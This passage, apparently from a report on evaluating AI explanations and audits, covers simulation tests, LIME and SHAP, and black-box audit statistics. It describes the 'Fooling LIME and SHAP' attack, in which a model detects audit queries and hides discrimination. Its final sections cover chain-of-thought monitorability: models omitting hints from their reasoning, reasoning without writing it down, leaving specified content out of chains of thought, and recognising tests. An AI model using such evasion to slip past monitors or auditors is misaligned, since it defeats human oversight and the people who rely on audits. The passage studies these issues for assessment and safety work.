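The averages hide a split among participants. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines (80%) correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict well. When asked about the AI's rule, some participants described only the heatmap, as if they had not looked at the line beneath it.

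Every group received a heatmap, so the experiment measured how much errors in an explanation reduce understanding, not how much an explanation helps compared with having none. The rule was also much simpler than what a large network computes. Even with these limits, the result means that a developer who improves a faithfulness score from 55% to 70% can't assume that users will understand more.

### Feeling able to predict

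Many studies ask people whether they understand a system, which is much easier than testing whether they can predict it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, 128 people gave higher ratings for understanding and trust when AI-written explanations accompanied charts about a model's decisions. Such ratings measure perceived understanding, which can differ from what people can demonstrate.

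In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people with fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than chance. These ratings tracked prediction accuracy only among people with fully correct explanations, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even in this group, the relationship appeared mainly among people who predicted at least 80% of the test lines correctly, and was almost absent among the rest. These subgroups had only 23 and 28 members, so the finding needs replication.

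Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings predicted their success either. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

One possible reason is that researchers ask about the wrong feeling. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire specifically about prediction, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They had 200 people use a program that labels the sentiment of texts, and varied its explanations and its randomness. Explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but not how well people predicted it. Randomness made people's predictions worse, but the program didn't seem less predictable to them.

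People who found the program more predictable tended to predict it better, while people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. Asking people how predictable they find a program is therefore more useful than asking how much they trust it, but neither question can replace testing their predictions.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulation tests need many participants, and researchers have tried to replace those people with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained programs to take Hase and Bansal's forward test. After 16 training examples, the programs scored 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% with no explanation. People had scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%, respectively. The programs were more accurate in all three conditions, but the ranking was the same. They also received the explanation of each input when predicting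 the model's output for it, so some of their success may have come from explanations that revealed the answer.

Large language models need no such training because they can read the instructions meant for people. Kenny and colleagues gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models that handle both text and images. They compared only the rankings of different explanations because they did not expect the models to match people's scores. They reasoned that the rankings could still match, just as two badly calibrated thermometers can both show which of two rooms is warmer.

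Using a language model in place of people to compare explanations works as long as the model's errors are similar for each type of explanation. In one of the human studies, people learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. They reached 63.6% accuracy with explanations of what would have changed the result and 61.4% with causal explanations, a gap of 2.2 points. Suppose a language model scores 10 points too high with the first type and 11 too high with the second. Its scores would be 73.6% and 72.4%, so the first type would still rank higher. If the second error were 13 points, the order would reverse.

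All 14 models tended to agree with the human rankings, but less reliably where the differences between explanations were small. In a study where health workers used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 tended toward the correct result, but only five did so clearly. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement tests with people.

Research outside explainability gives further reason for caution about using language models in place of people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had language models rate the accuracy of news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others distorted their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Such errors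 would be especially harmful in tests of explanations, since most of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested had no clear effect on people.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues identified a more basic problem. They asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. Some models received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still predicted more than 70% of its answers on several datasets.

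The classifier was right on only half of the test items, so a model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, a model must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%). It can do this without any information about the classifier, presumably because different models tend to misclassify the same texts.

Adding explanations changed little. One task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart by their biographies. One explanation method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist", and another listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it. The average score was 71.2% with either method, although the second seems far more informative.

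One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues then added a dummy explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. The dummy explanation beat every real method of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its answers.

Language models may still make some use of explanations. Three of the four that Poché and colleagues tested showed small gains, clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 15 billion weights, and answered without reasoning first. Poché and colleagues recommend testing with more items that the classifier gets wrong, unfamiliar tasks, and a dummy explanation that leaks the answer. If an explanation method does no better than the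 dummy, the test gives no evidence that it conveys more than the labels.

### Prediction and knowledge of the mechanism

People can also pass a prediction test by using a shortcut. Suppose someone believes that Scorer A ignores income and approves anyone with at most two missed payments. If every applicant in the test is in income band 5, this person will predict every decision correctly. But they will wrongly predict approval for an applicant in band 3 with one missed payment, whom Scorer A refuses with a score of 3. A good test therefore includes inputs on which the most plausible wrong rules give different answers from the right one. Counterfactual simulation is well suited to this, because the tester can change an applicant's income while keeping the number of missed payments the same.

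Some wrong accounts of a system will pass any practical prediction test, perhaps including the claim that COMPAS uses race. An assessor who has to know whether a system uses race needs its formula or, if the system is a neural network, tests on its internals.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people could predict the AI's output well without being able to explain its rule. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the test lines with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to match the highlighted shape to a class without being able to put it into words, much as people recognize a face they couldn't describe. Or they may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. A single written answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

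Some people also scored poorly despite naming the right rule. Of the 17 people with 85% correct explanations who named it, nine scored below 80%. Some probably knew what to look for but looked in the wrong place because the highlight had moved. A poor score can therefore reflect a fault in the explanation as well as a failure to understand it.

*Rules or Weights?* compares a person's predictions with both the model's output and the output that the explanation implies. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, someone who applies it perfectly will score 100% against the explanation and 90% against the model. Someone who misreads it will usually score lower on both. The two scores help separate how well the person understands the explanation from how faithful the explanation is to the model, though *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cautions that simulation tests do not directly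 establish whether people have understood the explanation.

People who predict a system accurately can still oversee it poorly. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, the people who could best predict the model also gave estimates closest to its unreasonable price for the three-bathroom apartment. A test for people who will have to overrule a system needs to include cases the system gets wrong and require them to give the right answer.

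## What can be concluded from inputs and outputs

An assessor who can only query a system can still explain its decisions by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. These explanations can be accurate and useful, but a dishonest owner can make them wrong. Even millions of queries may not prove that a system is free of faults, though a single query may be enough to prove that it has one.

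### Altering inputs and fitting a local model

The simplest approach is to change one input at a time. Scorer A, for example, adds 2 points per income band and subtracts 3 per missed payment, with a pass mark of 4. An assessor who saw its scores could recover its weights this way.

Removing one input at a time can fail to reveal that an input matters if another input can substitute for it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so neither seems to matter, even though the lender would refuse the applicant if both were removed.

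LIME, the method that helped people most in Hase and Bansal's experiment, changes many inputs at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. For a program that sorts texts by topic, it works as follows:

1. Describe the text as a list of words that are present or absent, whatever the classifier itself works with.
2. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
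3. Send each copy to the classifier and record the probability it gives to the topic.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded probabilities, so that the errors on the closest copies count most.

In symbols, the last step is to find the simple model g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies z, where f is the classifier and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The weights in g are the explanation.

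Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, to examine a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem.

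The explanation can only use the terms the assessor has chosen. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", LIME can't explain this by hiding patches of the picture. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's behavior is complicated even near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. LIME's results also vary by chance because it picks the copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

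A good local fit may still reveal little about the whole model. Suppose Scorer A's bank discloses only decisions, and the assessor asks about an applicant in band 9 with no missed payments. Scorer A approves everyone within one band and one missed payment of this applicant, so the fitted model gives both inputs a weight of zero. Those weights are correct for similar applicants but don't help the assessor work out Scorer A's formula.

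### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, and called the method SHAP. It starts from an average case, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Since the change can depend on the order in which features are added, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

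For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Scorer A has two features, so there are two orders in which they can be changed from the average applicant's values to the actual applicant's. If the average applicant is in income band 3 with one missed payment, their score is 6 − 3 = 3. The actual applicant is in band 5 with two missed payments. Changing income first raises the score from 3 to 7, and changing missed payments then lowers it to 4. Changing missed payments first lowers the score from 3 to 0, and changing income then raises it to 4. In both orders, income contributes +4 and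 missed payments contribute −3, which together account for the rise from 3 to 4.

The order makes no difference here because Scorer A is a weighted sum. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for weighted sums with independent features is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This gives 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 and −3 × (2 − 1) = −3.

For the lender who approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, the order does matter. If we start from an applicant with neither, whichever is added first turns a refusal into an approval and gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. This method finds both inputs, which changing one input at a time missed.

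A Shapley value makes sense only alongside the comparison it is based on. Two missed payments lower this applicant's score by three points compared with the average applicant, but by six compared with someone who has never missed one. Someone who hears only "−3" could easily mistake it for the full penalty.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way of sharing credit that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation, since 20 features already form more than a million sets, so SHAP usually estimates them from a sample. One version fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but uses the Shapley formula to set how much each copy counts in the fit.

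### The smallest change that flips a decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. To find one, an assessor or a program tries various changes, keeps those that flip the decision and picks the smallest.

Suppose Scorer A refuses an applicant in income band 5 with three missed payments, who scores 1. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would score 4 and the bank would approve the loan. Moving up one income band would raise the score only to 3, but moving up two would raise it to 5. Which change is smallest depends on how many income bands count as much as one missed payment, and that can't be determined from the model. The applicant may also care more about which change is possible, since nobody can undo a missed payment but income may rise.

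A counterfactual explanation needs only the system's decisions, and anyone with query access can check it by submitting both the original and the changed application. This makes it easier to verify than a LIME or SHAP explanation, though it covers only one applicant.

Casper and colleagues object that many counterfactual explanations made from queries are misleading, because the methods don't reliably identify which inputs cause the output. This can happen when a search changes several inputs together, some of which have no effect. If two queries differ in only one input and a consistent system gives them different decisions, that input caused the change. This shows how the model responds to the input, but not everything that would follow from changing it in real life. For example, an applicant who gets a better-paid job may also move house, which could also affect a lender's decision.

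### Scorer B and the missing features

Scorer B has the same pass mark as Scorer A but uses a postcode band, which ranks neighbourhoods by income, in place of the applicant's own income band:

score = 2 × postcode band − 3 × missed payments

Both scorers receive a form with all three items, and each ignores one of them. If every past applicant's postcode band was the same as their income band, the scorers will agree on every past application, and no one can tell from the records which one the bank used. The difference could matter a great deal, because in a segregated city a postcode may stand in for race.

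An assessor can tell the two scorers apart by changing only the postcode. Both scorers approve an applicant in band 5 for income and postcode with two missed payments. If the assessor lowers the postcode band to 4, Scorer A still gives 4 and approves, while Scorer B gives 8 − 6 = 2 and refuses. An assessor who sees only decisions has to choose an applicant near the pass mark. For someone in band 9 with no missed payments, lowering the postcode by one band would reduce Scorer B's score from 18 to 16, and Scorer B would still approve.

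Whether Shapley values reveal the difference depends on how the method fills in missing features. A model can't score a form with blanks, so the method fills them with values from past applicants and averages the resulting scores. The *marginal* version draws these values from all past applicants, while the *conditional* version draws them only from applicants who match the known features.

The table gives the results for the applicant in band 5 with two missed payments. The average applicant is in band 3 for both income and postcode and has one missed payment. Missed payments are assumed to be unrelated to either band.

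| Scorer | Version | Income | Postcode | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marginal | +4 | 0 | −3 |
| A | Conditional | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| B | Marginal | 0 | +4 | −3 |
| B | Conditional | +2 | +2 | −3 |

In the marginal version, postcode gets no credit under Scorer A because changing it never changes the score. In the conditional version, knowing that the postcode band is 5 reveals that the income band is also 5, which raises the expected score by four points. Whichever band is considered first gets all four points, so each gets two on average. The conditional version gives the same result for Scorer B, so it explains two different formulas identically.

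Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example, in which a model ignores one of two identical features. They conclude that the marginal version is right, because an explanation of a model should describe what happens when someone sets its inputs, regardless of how those inputs are related in the world. They also point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was better than the definition, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation were making it worse.

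*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that the conditional version is very sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive results. The dispute continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses a third version, which requires a diagram of how the features cause one another.

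The choice should depend on the question. An assessor who wants to know whether the bank's formula uses postcode needs the marginal version. The conditional version describes how much someone could learn about the score from the postcode, which may be of interest even if the formula ignores it. But the marginal version requires querying the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a rich applicant with a poor postcode in a town with no such applicants, and a dishonest owner can exploit this.

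### Finding a failure and ruling one out

An assessor who finds one input on which a system fails can conclude that the system has a fault. If they find none, what they can conclude depends on how many inputs they tried and how they chose them.

If a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, the chance that it passes on all of n inputs drawn at random from that use is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So an assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 random queries can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, when no query fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of queries.

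A limit of 0.1% may be good enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it provides almost no information about a fault that appears on one input in a billion. The chance that 3,000 random queries would include such an input is about 3 in a million, and a 95% chance of including one would take about three billion queries. Some methods that use a model's weights aim to do better than random sampling. A rare trigger can also matter more than its frequency suggests, because an attacker who knows it can use it every time.

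Casper and colleagues therefore say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. It helps to assume that the system has few possible inputs and always responds to each one in the same way. If the form for Scorers A and B allows ten income bands, ten postcode bands and zero to nine missed payments, there are only 1,000 possible applications. An assessor could submit them all and rule out any fault in the decisions, which nobody can do with a language model.

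Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If auditors presume that a system complies with the rules, they have to prove that it doesn't, and the provider has no incentive to disclose more than required. If they presume that the system breaks the rules, the provider has to supply evidence that it complies.

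A statistical test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. If auditors start by assuming that a system is safe, 3,000 queries without a failure don't confirm that it is, but if they start by assuming that it fails at least once in 1,000 queries, the same result is statistically significant evidence that it fails less often. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring software for calling for statistical significance without specifying the starting assumption. They also caution that the usual error rates no longer hold when auditors test many properties or reuse the same data.

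### How explanations can be faked

All of this assumes that the system treats a test query like a real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built systems that do not. They imagined an owner who wants to use a discriminatory model and expects regulators to examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods query the model with altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The owner trains a detector to tell the two kinds apart, then sends inputs that look real to the discriminatory model and the rest to a harmless one.

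The researchers tried this on three datasets, with models that based their decisions only on race or gender. In the simplest version of the attack, the harmless model used a single innocuous feature.

| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants' records used to study COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities and crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
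| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Fooled" means that the explanation no longer ranked the hidden feature as most important. The last column shows how often, in real cases, the disguised system made the same decision as the original discriminatory model. The attack on LIME left every real decision unchanged, but the attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of them, so SHAP was harder to deceive, though still far from safe.

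The attack's success depends on how accurate the detector is. LIME still identified race as the most important feature when the detector was poor, but was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. SHAP started becoming vulnerable at about 0.45, but more gradually. A system built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both may help. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend against the attack.

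A bank could deceive even an assessor who submits invented applicants and changes only their postcode. It could recognise these applicants by their lack of a credit file, then give them Scorer A's decisions and everyone else Scorer B's. The assessor's test would then seem to show that postcode has no effect. Some language models can recognise tests, which raises a related problem.

Providers can deceive people even more easily when they write the explanations themselves. In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), Le Merrer and Trédan compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. They prove that a customer can never detect the lie from a single decision and explanation, because the provider can always invent a model that uses only permitted features and reaches the same decision for that customer, then explain that model instead.

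For example, Scorer B refuses an applicant in income band 5 and postcode band 4 with two missed payments. The bank could explain that it refuses everyone with at least two missed payments, which fits this applicant's case. But if the bank then approves someone in postcode band 5 with the same income and two missed payments, it has contradicted its explanation.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. Finding one proves that the provider uses something other than those features. If the provider uses a forbidden feature, at least one incoherent pair must exist, but it may be hard to find.

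To estimate how hard it is to detect discrimination this way, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data and treated four features as forbidden, namely employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another applicant's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that to be 99% confident of detecting discrimination, a user would need to test 160 pairs of inputs at the higher rate and 2,555 at the lower one. The formula for random queries gives lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700. Either way, a provider could prevent the test by limiting each user's queries.

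Customers might instead pool the decisions and explanations they have already received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases the customers would need. The researchers treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region of inputs where the rule should hold. To check it, the customers look for other cases in the region and count how often the rule gives the wrong answer.

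An explanation is hard to check if its region contains very few cases. If one applicant in 10,000 falls inside the region, a random sample of 10,000 applicants will include only one of them on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the smallest region. With too few cases, any checking method will, for some models and explanations, be wrong at least a third of the time about how many explanations are bad. They also give a method that works when the regions are large enough.

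The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives a different answer on the middle one. Any explanation that uses a weighted sum near a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

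These results concern people who can't choose their queries. An assessor who can choose them could send many inputs from inside the region, if they know what realistic inputs look like there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also think that explanations of simple tabular data can be checked, as long as the rules cover enough cases. Their theory doesn't cover SHAP, because a Shapley value doesn't come with a region where it should hold.

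### Harm or reasoning

Casper and colleagues made five objections to audits based on queries alone. Cathy O'Neil, who carries out such audits at her own company, answered each objection in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She argues that auditors should establish whether a system harms people and leave its reasoning to others.

| Objection by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
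|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones to try | Auditors can use all available records of how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
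| Explanations made from queries are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| Queries give little help with fixing faults | Fixing faults is an engineer's job, and auditors who did it would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's use of historical records has clear strengths in the case of Scorers A and B. If the bank had refused unusually many black applicants who could have repaid their loans, the records could show it whichever formula the bank used. The attack by Slack and colleagues would not hide those refusals, because the discriminatory model is still used for real cases.

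But an auditor can't use the records to tell the two scorers apart, and so can't predict what will happen when income and postcode stop matching. Suppose the bank expands into a city where many people with good incomes live in poor neighbourhoods. Scorer B will start refusing people whom Scorer A would approve, and an auditor who relies on records will discover this only after the bank has refused them. Casper and colleagues are right that past cases are not enough here, but the auditor could solve the problem without the weights by submitting one invented application with a different postcode.

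Whether the reasoning matters also depends on the auditor's standard. If the standard is equal outcomes, Scorer B is no worse than Scorer A as long as the two bands match. If a rule forbids lenders to use postcode at all, Scorer B breaks it on every application, even when both scorers agree, and O'Neil's tests of outcomes would miss the violation.

The objection about separate parts is harder to answer with queries. Suppose Scorer A is sound but the bank's form counts every missed payment twice. An applicant in band 5 with two missed payments would score 10 − 12 = −2 and be refused. A correct form attached to a scorer with a penalty of 6 would produce the same decisions, so queries to the whole system could never distinguish the two faults. O'Neil would reply that the audit has succeeded because it found that the bank refuses people it should approve. This is reasonable for an auditor who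 only has to detect harm, but a regulator who has to decide whether the bank or the supplier of the form is responsible needs to know which part is faulty.

Both sides are too pessimistic about explanations of simple systems. If Scorer A's bank tells an applicant that they would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, two queries can confirm it. The applicant has good reason to want this information even if the bank treats everyone fairly. O'Neil's scepticism is more persuasive for large networks, where an explanation may hold only for a very small range of similar inputs that nobody can check.

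Much of the disagreement comes from each side having different kinds of system in mind. O'Neil audits systems that have already made decisions about many people, so she has plenty of records, and the harms she looks for are common enough to appear in them. Casper and colleagues also want to assess general-purpose models before release, when no such records exist, and to find rare failures that could do great damage. Neither historical data nor a few thousand queries will help much in finding a harm that appears once in a billion uses, and waiting for it to appear in the records could be disastrous.

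Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the particular model in use. Training data can't provide this evidence, since the same data can produce many different models. If income and postcode bands always matched in the training records, the bank could have ended up with either scorer. An assessor who had only those records would know less than one who could send a single well-chosen query.

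Cen and Alur go too far, however, in calling the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. The attack on LIME and SHAP is a counterexample, and they themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

Recent accounts of auditing mostly start from black-box access. In Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes audits as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, also treats black-box access as the baseline but says any further access should match the purpose of the audit. For example, he recommends access to the weights for testing whether fine-tuning would remove a language model's safeguards.

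Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in law. An assessor could use queries to prove that the bank runs Scorer B, but would have to read the bank's records and talk to its staff to learn whether it chose postcodes because the data were cheap or because it wanted to keep certain people out.

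## What can be concluded from a model's own account of its reasoning

An assessor can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought. The model produces both kinds of account the way it produces all its text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the account describes the computation behind it. The chain of thought is an output, whether an access scheme classes it as black-box or grey-box evidence, and reading it does not show an assessor the model's activations.

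### Reasoning a model needs and reasons it adds later

A chain of thought can influence a model's decision, unlike a justification written afterward, however accurate that justification is. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the text as scratch paper. Suppose a bank replaces Scorer A with a language model and tells it to apply the same formula. For an applicant in income band 5 with two missed payments, the model writes that 2 × 5 = 10, that 3 × 2 = 6, and that 10 − 6 = 4, and it approves the loan. If it could not do the sum without writing down the 10 and the 6, its answer depended on those written steps.

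A model may in effect have decided to approve before it writes the calculation, so the order of the text doesn't show whether the calculation led to the decision. An assessor who can edit the text can check this by changing the 10 to an 8 and letting the model continue. Since 8 − 6 = 2, a model that relies on the written figure should now refuse. If it still approves, either the figure did not decide the case or the model noticed the mistake and corrected for it. The assessor can also make the model answer without written working. If it does just as well, it didn't need the text, and there is less reason to expect the text to contain the steps that decided the answer.

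Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, what it writes may be incomplete. For example, it might have to write out a sum but never mention why it counted a payment that was one day late as missed.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

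### The hint test

The standard way to test whether an account is faithful is to plant an influence and see whether the account includes it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to C.
4. Read its accounts of those answers and count how many acknowledge the hint.

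The first three steps are a black-box experiment, like changing only an applicant's postcode. They show that the hint affects the answers, but some models would have switched some answers anyway, since their answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and switches to the hinted option on 40 and to one of the other two options on 10. Chance would then explain about five switches per option, so the hint probably caused about 35 of the 40. If 14 of the model's accounts acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 14 out of 35, or 40%.

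In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. They used six types of hint, ranging from a professor's opinion to an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

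Both models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the logic of the test still holds. An account that omits a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful on that point, however plausible its details. Mentioning the hint is much weaker evidence that the model's accounts are faithful, because researchers choose hints that are easy to spot, and the same model may omit influences that nobody planted. An account is therefore much better evidence for the influences it mentions than against those it omits. If the bank's language model writes that it refused someone because of their postcode, the assessor has a definite lead to check with two applications. If the model doesn't mention the postcode, the assessor has learned little about whether it affected the decision.

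OpenAI researchers describe a broader version of the test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They make controlled changes to the input and check whether a monitor, here a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning, can detect the effect. Their score, as *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it, is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This score suits an assessor better than a count of how often the model admits an influence, because it credits influences that a careful reader could work out from the text and penalises false alarms.

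The newest models score worse on such measures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was markedly less revealing than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

That article was about a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release. The study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

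One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. The institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without written working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems estimated to take about six minutes.

This weakens an argument assessors have relied on. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the important steps must appear in its chain of thought, where a reader can look for them. The argument applied to a good deal of serious work when the limit was six minutes, but it applies to much less now that the limit is 40. Time spent on competition mathematics doesn't convert neatly into time spent assessing loans, but few loan applications seem likely to be harder than a 40-minute olympiad problem. For a decision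 that simple, a tidy chain of thought could be a rationale that the model didn't need in order to decide.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, helps to explain the change. The paper tracks how well models can reason without writing and how far they can control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after its first and longest phase of training, on large amounts of text). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

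Developers aim for lower perplexity in that phase, so a model can become better at unwritten reasoning without anybody intending it. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how much a reader can detect, but they expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. An assessor therefore can't assume that a new model needs its chain of thought because the previous one did.

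In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all the leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without reasoning in writing. Assessors could then judge which tasks a model has to reason about in writing before they rely on what it writes.

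### Control over what the text shows

A model that writes out its reasoning may be able to omit parts of it. However, in March 2026 OpenAI found that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. Telling the models that someone was monitoring the text increased their control slightly. Automatically optimised prompts meant to increase that control worked poorly on new kinds of instruction, such as writing with no spaces between words.

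By December the UK institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to. They still had trouble doing this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. The institute has no figures for how often models do anything like this in ordinary use. An assessor can conclude that a short chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than a very long one, but can't conclude that models routinely hide things.

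Past models may also have had more control than anyone realised. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on OpenAI's test than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

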